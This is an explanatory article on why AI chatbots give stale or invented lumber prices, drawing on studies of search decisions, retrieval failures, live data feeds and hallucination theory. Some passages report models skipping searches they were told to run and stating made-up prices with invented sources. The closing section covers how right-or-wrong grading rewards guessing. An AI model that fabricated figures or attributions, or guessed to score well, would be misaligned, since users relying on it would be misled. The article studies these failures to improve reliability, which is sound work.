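Another rule is to answer from memory when the model is confident and search when it isn't. The system can ask the model for a confidence score or try to infer its confidence from its internal activity. This works reasonably well for facts that don't change. On Kale's older questions, without search, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was between 0.08 and 0.14. A gap of 0.10 could mean claiming 90% confidence and being right 80% of the time. When search was available, the gap grew to between 0.17 and 0.27 because the models became overconfident. Kale still finds confidence useful for deciding when to search, but advises against relying on it alone.

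The rule has a deeper problem with prices, because a model can be certain and correct about what lumber cost in the last month its training data covers well, yet not know the current price. The better a model remembers an old price, the less likely the rule is to trigger a search for the new one. Models can also misjudge what they know. Under this rule, the small Qwen models that Qian and colleagues tested would rarely search because they overestimated their knowledge, while GPT-5 would search for most share prices because it underestimated its own.

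Uncertainty doesn't always lead to a search either. Mistral Small did not search for 152 of the news questions, and for 90 of those it chose "not enough information", although it had a tool that could have found the answer. When it did search, it was right 38 times out of 39. The model may favour the "not enough information" option, but *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) cites research that found a gap between judging that a tool is needed and using it. Another study it cites found that the gap narrows when a model has to state its judgement.

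### Searching by type of fact

A system can also sort questions by whether their answers change. Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, call questions with stable answers "evergreen" and the others "mutable". They trained a small model to sort questions in several languages and found that the distinction helped explain when GPT-4o searched. This method works well for the lumber question, because a price is mutable whether or not the user writes "today" and however confident the model is.

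The decision to search is less reliable when an answer depends on a changeable fact that the question doesn't mention. *BlindToChange* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) studied this with recent deaths and departures from office. For example, Tony Hoare, a British computer scientist, died in March 2026. A direct question asked whether he was alive, and an indirect one asked for veteran British computer scientists who could write a foreword for a new book. The study kept an indirect question only if the model recommended the person in all three attempts without search, so if the model later left the person out, it had probably found the news.

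Eight recent models nearly always found the change when asked directly, at least at high reasoning effort, a setting that makes a model do more work before answering. With the developers' own search tools, accuracy on the indirect questions at high effort was lower by a median of 27.5 percentage points for deaths and 15 points for departures from office. At low effort, the differences were 40.5 and 18.7 points.

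Phukan and colleagues then gave all the models the same search tool and recorded every search. They also told each model the date and its own cutoff, and instructed it to search before answering anything that might be time-sensitive. Claude Opus 4.7 still ran no search for 68% of the indirect questions about deaths at low effort and 23% at high effort. On a set of questions shared by several models, GPT-5.4 skipped the search 58.5% of the time at low effort but only 2.5% at high effort. These results make it plausible that a faster, cheaper setting would skip more searches, though they don't show what free chatbots do.

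The researchers suggest that models check officeholders more often because offices change hands routinely. A death is much less likely in any given month, but it rules the person out. They conclude that a system should consider both how likely a fact is to be out of date and how much the answer depends on it.

People often need a lumber price without asking for one. A user who writes "Help me budget for a two-car garage" needs current prices for framing lumber, panels and concrete. A system that classifies only the question might treat this as a request for advice and take those prices from its training data.

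### Weighing change against the cost of searching

The speed at which a price changes can be combined with the cost of a mistake in one rule. Let p be the chance that the remembered figure is still close enough, L the loss if the user relies on one that isn't, q the chance that a search finds the right figure, and c the cost of searching. Searching is worthwhile when

q(1 − p)L > c.

For the boiling point of water, p is almost 1, so the left side is close to zero and there is no reason to search. For a lumber price that GPT-6 Astra gave from memory on its release day, p was 19% under the earlier assumptions of 35% volatility and a 5% margin. Kale found that models with search correctly answered between 61% and 71% of questions about recent changes, so 0.7 is a reasonable, if slightly generous, value for q. If c is one cent, searching pays once a bad price would cost the user about two cents.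 At the 8% volatility estimated for Madison's index, p is 71% and the threshold is only about five cents. Counting the user's wait as another 24 cents raises the two thresholds to about 44 cents and US$1.23. With lumber at US$520 per thousand board feet, a 5% error on the lumber for a typical new house is US$390.

The calculation leaves out the risk that a search replaces a good figure with a bad one, but the margin is so wide that this hardly matters. The wide margin also means that a developer doesn't need to know the precise price volatility of every grade of board, because any current market price changes fast enough to justify a search.

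Import duties change in steps, so p is calculated slightly differently for them. The total charge on Canadian lumber changed three times in the 25 months to October 2026. If such changes came at random, the chance of at least one in the 126 days between GPT-6 Astra's cutoff and its release would be about 39%, which again justifies a search. In practice, duty reviews follow a schedule, so a system that knows it could estimate the chance more accurately.

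The rule should apply to each figure an answer needs, which would cover the garage budget, but it needs two exceptions. A past price, such as the close of lumber futures on 7 May 2021, no longer changes, so the only reason to search is that the model may get it wrong. If the user has pasted in a supplier's quotation and wants a total, the quotation is the right source.

Developers of a timber price assistant should have the software run a price search whenever a request calls for a current market price, before the model starts its answer. They should not rely only on instructions to the model, because the models in *BlindToChange* often failed to search even when told to.

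## Why an answer can be out of date even after a search

A system that searches for every price will still give some old ones. Even with search, the models Kale tested answered only 61% to 71% of questions about recent changes correctly. The answer is current only if the model words the query well, the search engine returns a current page, and the model reads that page and picks the right number from everything it found.

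### From the query to the price

Suppose a builder asks a chatbot at the start of July 2026 what framing lumber costs, and the most useful answer is Madison's index for the week ending 26 June. The percentage changes NAHB published imply the index was about US$538.

The model first writes a search query. If most of the recent lumber reports in its training text are from 2025, it may add "2025" to the query, and the search engine will then favour pages from the wrong year. The wording also affects which kind of price the search returns. "Lumber price today" is likely to match free pages about futures, while "Madison's Lumber Prices Index" matches trade news about wholesale prices. The builder used neither phrase, so the model chose the wording, and that choice may have committed it to a futures price before it read any pages.

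The search engine then ranks the pages it finds, and it can put last year's report above last week's. A year-old page has had longer to collect links from other websites, and search engines commonly rank a page higher when more sites link to it. In late June 2025 the index was at about US$505, and a chatbot that copies that number gives a price 6% too low, although the page is genuine and its figure was once correct.

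Sometimes the best source requires a subscription. Software that opens a full price list from Fastmarkets or Madison's without one will probably receive only a title, a few introductory sentences and an invitation to subscribe. Even though the search found the right source, the model must then use a free headline average, an older article that quoted the list, or a figure from its training data.

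A free page doesn't help either unless the model opens it. Search tools often return only a short extract from each page, called a snippet, and the model has to make another request to read the rest. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) studied what happens when models don't, using facts that had changed after their cutoffs. It tested one commercial model with its normal web search and six configurations of open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) with search results that the researchers controlled. The models often answered from snippets alone, and those answers were more likely to be outdated and to cite a page that did not support them. This is only an association, and some questions may be harder in both respects, but it is what one would expect for prices, because a snippet has little room for a unit, a currency or a delivery month.

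Reading the page doesn't guarantee a current answer. Walters and colleagues examined the open-weight models layer by layer and found that new evidence could influence a model's internal predictions, but that the final answer could still favour the old value. A chatbot could therefore have this week's lumber report in the conversation and still give last year's price.

After a search, the conversation may contain half a dozen lumber prices, and the model has to choose among them. It can mistake the futures price for a composite price, or Interfor's Canadian dollars for US dollars, and either error is large enough to make a budget badly wrong. A builder who needs lumber in September could also get the July futures price, even from a page that is correct and up to date.

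### Finding the stage that failed

You can't tell from a wrong price alone which of these stages produced it. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) developed a way to find out, as part of a set of tools and tests called TREK. They start with a question the model got wrong, the correct answer, the pages known to support that answer, and a record of the model's queries and search results. They then run two separate tests.

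The retrieval test checks whether the search results included the supporting pages. If they didn't, a second language model looks for the same information elsewhere in the results. If the information is missing there too, the model judges whether the queries were worded to find it. The fault lies with retrieval if they were, and with the earlier step of writing the queries if they weren't.

In the other test, the researchers examine how the model used the evidence. They give it only the supporting pages and ask the question again. If it still answers wrongly, they call the failure one of interpretation. If it answers correctly, they add the original search results, along with any supporting page the search had missed, and ask again. If the model now answers wrongly, the failure is one of distraction, because it could answer correctly from the supporting pages alone.

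In the lumber example, suppose the user wanted Madison's index for 19 June, US$533, and the chatbot gave the futures price, US$633.50. If the model had searched for "lumber futures June 2026", this would be a wording failure. If it had searched for Madison's index and no page with the figure came back, the search engine would be at fault. The researchers would then give the model only the Madison's report. If it copied a yearly average from the report's table, it would have an interpretation problem. If it gave US$533 but went back to US$633.50 when the researchers restored the futures pages, it would have been distracted by them.

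Two human reviewers checked the method's verdicts on 94 failures. Agreement was very high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.93 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

Hu and colleagues applied the method to 144 questions about fast-changing facts, taken from three existing tests. At high reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 answered 48.6% correctly without search and 70.1% with OpenAI's own search tool. The score without search is surprisingly high. One likely reason is that 91 of the questions refer to 2025 and GPT-5.4's stated cutoff is the end of August 2025, so the model could have learned many of the answers in training. It could not have learned last week's lumber price that way.

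The second figure is a poor estimate of how often a chatbot gets a simple price right, because many of the questions were deliberately difficult. The largest group has 64 questions, each revised until leading models failed it. GPT-5.4 with search scored 54.7% on that group and 85.7% on the easiest. Without the high-effort setting, GPT-5.4 with search answered only 44.4% of all the questions correctly, which is lower than its high-effort score without search.

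The failure analysis covered GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, both at high effort. Something went wrong after retrieval in 88.9% of GPT-5.4's reviewed failures, while the wording or the search was at fault in 27.8%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 100% and 23.1%. Each model's shares add up to more than 100% because one failure can involve both kinds of fault. Most of the faults after retrieval were distraction, so Hu and colleagues concluded that conflicting evidence is the main bottleneck for leading models.

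The paper's significance tests imply that only 18 failures were reviewed for GPT-5.4 and 26 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the difference is still large enough to be convincing, at least for models with a good search tool. Both models used OpenAI's search in these runs. When the researchers connected GPT-5.4 to DuckDuckGo instead, its accuracy fell to 36.1%, and with Tavily, a search service for AI systems, it was 41.0%. Both scores are lower than its score without search.

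A timber merchant who connects a strong model to a cheap search service may therefore have a serious retrieval problem that the analysis of OpenAI's search wouldn't show. A good search tool can't make up for a weak model, either. The open-weight Gemma 4 31B answered 15.3% of the questions correctly without search and 17.4% with it.

### Why the newest page may be the wrong one

A system that resolves conflicting evidence by taking the most recent page can still give the wrong price. On a Wednesday afternoon, the newest lumber price online is probably a futures quote from a few minutes ago, while the latest Madison's index describes the week that ended the previous Friday. The system will give the futures price to a user who asked about wholesale lumber. Hu and colleagues found that taking the most recent page would do very well on two earlier tests, because nearly all the misleading documents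 in them were older than the correct one, but real search results don't always follow that pattern.

Some systems strongly favor recent information. *An Agent Framework for Real-Time Financial Information Searching with Large Language Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes FinSearch, which weights each search result by 24 divided by its age in hours. A result from an hour ago gets a weight of 24, and one from a day ago gets 1. Anything 72 hours old or more gets zero.

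That may suit news about shares, but it would discard good lumber prices. Lesprom Network published the Madison's index for the week ending Friday 5 June at 01:17 on 9 June. The price was already about 73 hours old by then if its age is counted from the end of that Friday, so it would have had no weight from the start. If its age is counted from publication, it would have had no weight after 12 June, although it could still have been the latest value available. A sensible age limit depends on how often the publisher issues the figure.

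Hu and colleagues tested which kinds of conflicting document harm answers most by giving models fixed sets of documents for the same 144 questions. Some documents were out of date. Others covered a slightly different subject, such as the United States when the question was about the whole world, and for these the researchers chose newer documents where they could. They also made some documents misleading by putting a new date on an old article or changing a name or number in a correct one. The table gives the results for GPT-5.4 mini at high effort.

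| Documents given to the model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Only those that support the correct answer | 70.8% |
| With outdated documents added | 64.6% |
| With outdated and slightly off-target documents added | 55.6% |
| With redated and falsified documents as well, web addresses visible | 43.1% |
| The same documents, web addresses hidden | 34.0% |

The sets were of similar length, so the kind of document explains the differences better than the amount of text does. Old pages alone lowered the model's score by about six percentage points, and adding pages about a neighbouring subject more than doubled the loss. Those added pages are the most like the results of an ordinary lumber search, in which a futures report, a southern pine average and a retailer's price list can all look like an answer. The falsified documents are less typical, and the researchers acknowledge that theirs may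 not represent real misinformation.

The models also relied heavily on the dates and website names attached to documents. When the researchers swapped the dates of correct and outdated documents without changing the text, accuracy fell by 7.3 points. Swapping the website names of correct and deliberately misleading documents lowered it by 23.6 points. A website that puts today's date on every page, including a two-year-old article about lumber, could mislead a model in the same way.

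Asking the model to check each document for relevance and reliability before answering raised accuracy from 43.1% to 57.6% with the deliberately misleading documents, but lowered it slightly, from 55.6% to 52.8%, with the more ordinary mixture. For prices, the system can use a more specific remedy: first discard every figure for the wrong product, place, unit or kind of price, then take the newest one left.

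### When a report contradicts itself

That remedy works only if each page is consistent with itself. Two reports about Madison's index from the spring of 2026 show that a page can be recent, free to read and about exactly the right price, yet give two incompatible answers.

Lesprom's *Madison's Lumber Prices Index holds at $524 per mfbm* (2026) covers the week ending 1 May. According to its summary line, the index had dropped 5% in a month, from US$552. The article underneath also gives a 5% decline but puts the earlier value at US$522. The US$522 is almost certainly a typing error in one digit, because a move from US$552 to US$524 is a fall of 5.1%, while a move from US$522 would be a rise of 0.4%.

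A chatbot that copied it could tell a builder that prices had barely moved in April. The difference between the two starting values comes to US$450 for a house that needs 15,000 board feet.

Lesprom Network's notice of 9 June puts the index at US$521, US$1 below an earlier value. The summary line compares it with "June 2025 levels", while the article compares it with the US$522 recorded one month earlier. The article is more likely to be right, because the index was at US$524 in the week ending 1 May, which makes US$522 a week later plausible. For the summary to be right as well, the index would have to have been at US$522 in early June 2025 and, based on NAHB's yearly change, at about US$505 by the end of that month. Lumber can fall 3% in three weeks, so this is possible, but nothing in the article supports it.

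The June notice also wrongly describes the index as an average of western species, though its list includes eastern spruce-pine-fir. A model that relied on the description could mislead a buyer in Quebec into thinking the index leaves out eastern lumber.

The June summary line also appears in the page's description tag, text in the page's code that search engines often display as the snippet. A model that didn't open the page would probably see only the doubtful comparison with 2025. Opening the page would help in June, but in May the summary was right and the article was wrong, so always trusting the full article would also lead to errors.

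Checking the citation wouldn't catch these errors, because the page does contain the number. Recalculating the percentage from the two prices would catch the May error, and a program can do that almost instantly. Catching the June error requires another source, such as the notice from a month earlier. Both notices are consistent about the current value, so a chatbot asked only for this week's index would have had the right answer. The risky questions here are about how far the price has moved, and they are common because a builder deciding whether to buy now wants to know the direction as well as the level.

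### Testing against answers that change

The reference answers that researchers use to test chatbots on current prices also go out of date. In the TREK study, Hu and colleagues examined errors in the reference answers and found that 76% occurred because the facts had changed since the answers were written.

*LiveSearch* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by storing each question with a program that finds the answer. The program requests data from a professional financial service, selects one value and formats it. One question might be about a share's closing price on the most recent trading day. Its wording never changes, but every day the software updates the dates in the request, reruns the program and saves the result, so no person or language model has to supply the new answer. A fixed rule for each question determines how closely a chatbot's answer must match the saved one.

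The tested models can search the web and open pages but can't use the professional service. Six recent models scored within a narrow range.

| Model | Correct with web search |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 76.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.2% |
| Step 5 Preview | 74.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 74.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 73.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 70.9% |

These models were among the strongest available in September 2026, yet each still missed about a quarter of the answers. The scores probably understate performance on everyday questions, because Wang and colleagues first removed the types of question that every model answered correctly in a trial run. However, each question needed only a single value, with no calculation or second fact to look up.

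From 14 to 16 September 2026, 76 of 109 reference answers (70%) changed at least once. A system that repeated the previous day's answer would have failed on 66 questions on the second day and 68 on the third. The researchers chose facts that can change daily and used a tight margin for error, so many of these changes may have been small. A builder who can accept a 5% error would have found many of the old answers good enough.

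Four answers from the first day were wrong on the second and right again on the third. An old price can also be in line with the market again, as the futures price from June 2025 was a year later.

A model's average score can also stay the same while the questions it gets right change. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 57 of 85 questions correctly on both 14 and 16 September, but by the second date 11 of its correct answers had become wrong and 11 wrong ones had become right. A user who finds a chatbot's price accurate on Monday therefore has limited grounds for trusting its answer to the same question on Wednesday. Each model ran only once per day, so part of this change is ordinary variation between runs.

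When Wang and colleagues looked at the mistakes, they found that too little searching was rarely the cause. The models usually ran several searches and compared two or three pages. They went wrong on details, each of which has a counterpart in lumber:

- Some used the wrong definition. Websites adjust the past prices of Hong Kong shares in different ways, and models copied a figure with the wrong adjustment. A lumber price with freight and duty included differs from one without them in much the same way.
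- Some misunderstood "latest". For a share that hadn't traded that day, models reported the empty day instead of the last day with trades. Lumber futures trade thinly, so a distant delivery month could easily cause this mistake.
- Some trusted a secondary source. Models that took the yield on two-year Chinese government bonds from a website that collects figures reported 1.247%, while the official value was 1.2439%. Most lumber prices on free websites are also second-hand.

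LiveSearch does not cover commodities such as lumber. Its questions are in Chinese and concern shares, funds, indices and economic statistics. Questions about lumber could be harder, since more of the reliable data requires a subscription, or easier, since an index that changes once a week gives websites time to update. The method would work well for lumber. A program that requested Madison's index every week and the September futures price every day would be enough to start a lumber version, provided the publishers allowed it.

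An earlier test, FinSearchComp, applies the same principle to some of its 635 questions, which financial experts wrote in two languages and three tiers. Wang and colleagues report that fixed scripts recalculate the reference values in the time-sensitive tier after the market closes. Answers in the other two tiers don't change, and the most complex tier is deliberately about the past, so the hardest questions don't test whether a model can find a current figure. The *Seed1.8 Model Card* (2026) describes FinSearchComp as requiring models to extract data from unstructured reports, search several times for one calculation and distinguish between similar financial definitions. Someone pricing lumber from trade news and sawmill reports needs the same skills.

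Even a correct answer may be hard to check. *FinFIRST* (2026) tested 15 model configurations on 123 financial search tasks and graded both their answers and their evidence. In 17.48% of the attempts with a correct answer, the chain of evidence was incomplete or impossible to verify. Claude Opus 5 did best, meeting 87.59% of the individual criteria but scoring 69.11% under the strict pass rule. The models were worse at calculating and composing the answer than at finding the raw information, which agrees with the TREK result. Without its evidence, even an accurate answer has limited value to a lumber buyer, who can't tell it from an old one.

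### What a live data feed fixes

A live data feed avoids most of these stages because it has no pages to rank or snippets to misread. Hu and colleagues excluded prices that change by the minute from their study because they believe such prices need specialised tools instead of general web search.

But a model can still misuse a feed. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ReLiveGym*, using recorded data from 1 to 15 March 2026. Every hour for 14 simulated days, a model had to report the current prices of three assets, about 1,000 prices in all. It could get them from the public data feeds of three exchanges. An answer counted as correct if it was within 0.05% of the median of the three exchanges' prices at that moment. For a lumber contract at US$633.50, that would be a margin of 32 cents.

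The researchers also added nine faults like those exchanges report on their status pages. Five were maintenance periods of between 14 minutes and more than three hours, one was a half-hour outage, and three were longer spells of poor service at one exchange. A model could often get around these faults by using the other exchanges.

The study tested three ways of getting a model to act on time. In the first, the model chose how long to sleep between checks. In the second, it wrote a program that could watch the feed and return control to the model when needed. In the third, a schedule woke the model. The table gives average accuracy over several runs for five of the eight models.

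| Model | Model chooses when to wake | Model writes a program | Schedule wakes the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 terra | 99.4% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| GPT-5.6 luna | 68.2% | 73.9% | 99.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.2% | 88.8% | 96.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 57.0% | 99.8% | 37.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 46.8% | 54.7% | 61.6% |

Access to current data was not enough to ensure a current price in these simulations. GPT-5.6 terra was almost perfect in every arrangement, so the faults in the feeds were manageable, but DeepSeek V4 Flash missed between 38% and 53% of the prices with the same feeds. Results for a single model could also vary enormously between runs. Models sometimes slept too long or strayed from their instructions, and some used up their budget before the two weeks ended.

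Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did best when it wrote a program that fetched the prices and sent the reports itself. This suggests that in a timber price assistant, ordinary software should fetch the price on schedule and the model should explain it. Writing a program was also much cheaper for some models. GPT-5.6 luna cost about US$7 per run when a schedule started it every time and about one cent when it wrote a program, though its programs were less reliable.

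A lumber feed would have difficulties that this test didn't include, the first of which is licensing. A developer who wants to pass the detailed Madison's or Random Lengths price lists on to customers would need a licence that allows it, and an ordinary subscription may not.

Outages are also harder to work around. The models in ReLiveGym could compare three exchanges, but CME is the only exchange for the lumber contract that most reports quote. If its feed fails, the software can at best give the last price it received and its time. A few hours' outage hardly matters for a weekly index. But Madison's publishes 50 weeks a year, so during a break a working feed can return an index value that is two weeks old.

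A quote can also be older than it looks. Free futures prices are delayed, which is harmless for a builder but can cost a trader money when the market is moving fast. In a thin market, the last trade may be much older than the delay suggests. Software that shows when the price was requested, rather than when the trade took place, will make an old price look new.

A feed returns whatever series the program requests, even if the user meant a different one. A program that always requests the nearest futures contract will switch to another delivery month when that contract expires, and the price may jump even though the market hasn't moved. One that still requests CME's old random-length contract may get an error or, worse, the contract's final price. To prevent this, the software should check that the contract still trades before passing on the price, and give the model the series name, unit,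 currency, delivery month and trade time along with the number.

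## Admitting that a figure is missing, estimating it, or inventing it

When a search finds nothing useful or a data feed fails, a chatbot can still generate a plausible price, even without data to base it on. It can also decline to answer, give an older price with its date, or offer an estimate. Only some of these answers are safe for a builder to use, and the builder often can't tell from the wording which kind they have received.

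### Five possible answers

Suppose a builder asks a chatbot in late June 2026 what framing lumber costs, when the latest value of Madison's index is US$533. The chatbot can't look up that value, but it can reproduce the mid-February one, US$497, from its training data.

| Kind of answer | Example |
|---|---|
| Abstention | "I don't have a current price for framing lumber." |
| Dated old figure | "Madison's index was about US$497 in mid-February 2026. I haven't checked it since." |
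| Labelled estimate | "It's probably between US$460 and US$540 now, judging by US$497 in mid-February and how far the index usually moves in four months." |
| Stale figure | "Framing lumber costs US$497." |
| Invented figure | "Framing lumber costs US$548, according to Madison's latest report." |

The first three are honest because they describe the information the system has. They can still disappoint the builder, because the abstention doesn't help with a budget and the estimate would have been wrong if the index had jumped to US$600. The estimate's range is based on the 8% yearly volatility estimated for Madison's index and has roughly a 90% chance of containing the new value.

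The stale figure and the dated one are the same number, and the stale one is misleading only because it lacks a date. The invented figure is the more accurate of the two bad answers, since US$548 is about 3% too high and US$497 is about 7% too low. One accurate answer therefore can't show whether a number had any basis. A builder who relied on the invented price would have been lucky this time, with no reason to expect an equally close figure next week.

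A chatbot can also invent the source. Adding "according to Madison's latest report" makes the number more persuasive, but an invented attribution is false even if the number is right. An invented source is often easier to expose than an invented price because a reader can look for the report.

Some answers fall between these kinds. A figure that blends Madison's index with the futures price was never correct, so it isn't stale, but it has some basis in the training data. It would be a crude estimate if the AI labelled it with something like "roughly, from memory", but without such a label it misleads the builder as much as an invented figure would.

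### Why an undated price can't be classified

The price record alone shows why an undated price is so hard to classify. During the pandemic, lumber futures rose from under US$300 to nearly US$1,670 and then fell back below US$500, coming close to almost every price in that range along the way. If a chatbot gives a price of US$812 without a date, nobody can show that it was never right.

The number of published prices makes this worse. Madison's updates 497 prices in each of 50 weekly reports, or 24,850 values a year, while there are only 1,371 whole-dollar prices from US$300 to US$1,670. The published values cluster, so one year's reports don't include every price in that range, but over several years almost any plausible number will match some item in some week. An undated US$548 could be an old futures price, the correct price of a different board, or a guess.

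Naming the series and the date removes this freedom. Madison's index for the week ending 19 June 2026 has one correct value, which anyone with access to the series can compare with the chatbot's number. A guess could still pass this check, since a model that picked a number at random between US$400 and US$700 would have about an 18% chance of landing within 5% of US$533. The chance of passing three such checks on separate dates would be about 0.6%, if the guesses were independent and the true prices were similar.

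A failed check shows that a statement is false but not how the error arose. The model may have remembered a real price and attached the wrong week to it, or made up both. Wrong names are easier to classify than wrong prices, because only a few people have ever held a particular job and a made-up name rarely matches one of them.

### Old names and invented names

Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, used this property to separate old answers from invented ones. They wrote 3,511 questions about heads of government, sports coaches, company chairs and corporate owners, each for a particular year between 2010 and 2026. They took the full list of holders and dates for every post from Wikidata, a public database. They then asked six open-weight models the questions. The models had cutoffs between September 2022 and June 2024.

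When asked who coaches the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, Llama 2 gave the name of a former coach, Thomas Tuchel. The researchers call this stale recall. When asked about the Croatian club NK Lokomotiva, the model gave a name that isn't on the club's list of coaches, which they call confabulation.

The table shows the number of wrong answers about posts whose holder had changed since each model's cutoff. It combines two of the paper's categories, answers naming someone who left the post before the cutoff and answers naming someone who left after it, because both kinds of answer were once correct.

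| Model | Named a former holder | Named nobody on the list | Share not on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 355 | 864 | 71% |
| Mistral 7B | 104 | 395 | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 157 | 332 | 68% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37 | 226 | 86% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 127 | 135 | 52% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 70 | 187 | 73% |

Across the six models, 72% of these wrong answers matched no former holder, so most of them were not merely out of date.

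The share of invented names is probably too high for larger models. The six models have between 2 and 9 billion parameters (weights), and they evidently never learned many of these names, because they also made many mistakes about posts whose holder had not changed. The larger Gemma model invented a smaller share than the smaller one. The matching software would also have counted some real former holders as invented, because it treated ambiguous names as matching nobody.

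### Whether confidence gives an old answer away

A developer would like to catch both kinds of error before the user sees them. Many detection methods look for uncertainty, for example by measuring how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next pieces of text, or by asking the same question several times and checking whether the answers agree. Elbadry and colleagues tested whether such methods could identify questions whose answers had changed since the cutoff.

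They report the results as AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a method scores a randomly chosen changed fact higher than a randomly chosen unchanged one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect method would score 1. Averaged over the six models, the existing methods scored between 0.49 and 0.57, close to random guessing.

Repeating the question doesn't show whether a figure is current, because a model that has learned an old fact well will give the same old answer every time. A builder who asks for the price of lumber three times and gets US$497 each time still doesn't know whether that price is out of date.

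The models tended to be least certain when they invented an answer. Entropy, the usual measure of spread, averaged 1.12 for correct answers about unchanged facts, 1.99 for stale recall and 2.93 for confabulation. But the ranges overlapped a great deal. A threshold for flagging uncertain answers missed 55% of the stale ones, and the models gave 31% of stale answers with more confidence than the typical correct answer. They were also unsure about many facts that had not changed, which probably explains why uncertainty was so poor at identifying the ones that had.

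The researchers did much better with a probe, a small formula that takes a weighted sum of the model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer). They trained the probe on facts labelled as changed or unchanged and tested it on different facts. It scored between 0.83 and 0.95, depending on the model. A separate probe, trained to tell stale recall (an old answer) from confabulation (an invented one), scored between 0.89 and 0.99. This second probe could therefore detect the difference from the activations even when the user couldn't see it in the text.

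A model trained up to September 2022 has no record of a coach appointed in 2025, so its activations can't reveal the appointment itself. The probe behind the first result must be responding to something that tends to accompany change, such as a date far beyond the training data or several names competing as possible answers. Elbadry and colleagues limited the influence of dates by testing only questions about years after the cutoff, which lowered the scores by 0.07 on average.

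They also gave pairs of models identical questions about posts that had changed hands between the two models' cutoffs. The model with the earlier cutoff got the higher score in 97.5% to 99.8% of cases, depending on the pair. The researchers conclude that the probe reads what each model has stored rather than some property of the question. But each model had its own probe, which could have learned roughly which years were late for that model, so the test doesn't fully rule out an effect of the date.

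For lumber, the first probe would be of little use, because this week's price almost always differs from last year's and a builder wants to know by how much. The probe that separates old answers from invented ones would be more useful, because a remembered price is a reasonable starting point for an estimate, unlike an invented one. We don't know whether it would work for prices, which can be slightly wrong, because the study covers four kinds of office or ownership, where each answer is a distinct name.

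Elbadry and colleagues also write that using the internal signal to decide when to search takes fewer searches than using uncertainty, with comparable accuracy, but they give no figures for this. Even if it works, it requires access to the model's activations. The developer of a commercial chatbot has that access, as does anyone running an open-weight model, but a timber merchant who rents a model over the internet does not.

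### How training produces invented facts

The probe results raise the question of why a model answers confidently when something inside it could signal a problem. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers a two-part explanation, covering first pretraining, when a model learns to predict a large body of text, and then the tests that developers use afterwards.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" opens with an example in which DeepSeek-V3 was asked for co-author Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has not learned the date cannot work it out. It can still learn that a question about a birthday is usually followed by a day and a month.

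The mathematical argument compares writing an answer with judging one. Imagine giving the model a mixture of statements, half of them true and half of them plausible but false, and using the probability it assigns to each as a verdict on whether it is true. If the model often gets these verdicts wrong, it must also generate false statements. In its simplest form, the result is

error rate ≥ 2m − V/E − δ.

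Here m is the share of wrong verdicts, V is the number of valid statements and E is the number of plausible false ones. The last term, δ, measures one kind of mismatch between the model's probabilities and those of its training text. The researchers expect this mismatch to be small after pretraining.

With one correct whole-dollar price and 300 plausible wrong ones, V/E is about 0.003. If the model can't tell the correct price from the others, it classifies prices no better than chance, so m is close to one half. The lower limit on the error rate is then close to 100%, as expected, because a blind choice among 301 prices is nearly always wrong.

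How often a fact appears in the training text also affects whether a model invents an answer. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model that has only been pretrained to invent an answer to at least 20% of birthday questions. The share of facts that appear once indicates how many others never appear. The price of a particular grade of lumber in a particular week probably appears once or not at all.

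An approximate price can be useful, unlike an approximate birthday. Next week's lumber price is usually close to this week's, so a model that has learned the general level can produce a guess that is good enough for some purposes. The theory therefore explains why a model will often miss the exact price, but it doesn't imply that the guess will be useless.

### Why guessing pays in tests

After pretraining, developers train models to be helpful and to avoid confident errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests work against this. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing therefore never lowers a model's expected score, and raises it whenever the guess has any chance of being right.

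The researchers checked ten widely used tests. Nine graded answers as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit but might still score "I don't know" below a reasonable-looking answer with invented details. A developer who uses these scores to choose between two versions of a model will tend to choose the one that guesses more.

Their remedy is to take points away for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. For a chosen confidence level t, a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −t/(1 − t). The average score from answering is

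p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t).

Multiplying by 1 − t, which is positive, gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, or p − t. Answering therefore has a positive expected score only when the chance of being right is above t.

At t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 75% sure expects 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0, the same as for abstaining. At 80% it expects to gain 0.2 points by answering, and at 60% to lose 0.6. (The paper gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2 points, which must be a slip, because a penalty of 2 would make guessing worthwhile above 67%.)

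The rule would discourage a chatbot from giving a 126-day-old lumber price as the current one, because that answer would lose points on average. At 35% yearly volatility, the old price has a 19% chance of still being within 5% of the market, and the average loss is about 2.2 points. At the 8% volatility estimated for Madison's index, the chance is 71% and the average loss is 0.16 points. An ordinary test would reward the chatbot for answering in both cases.

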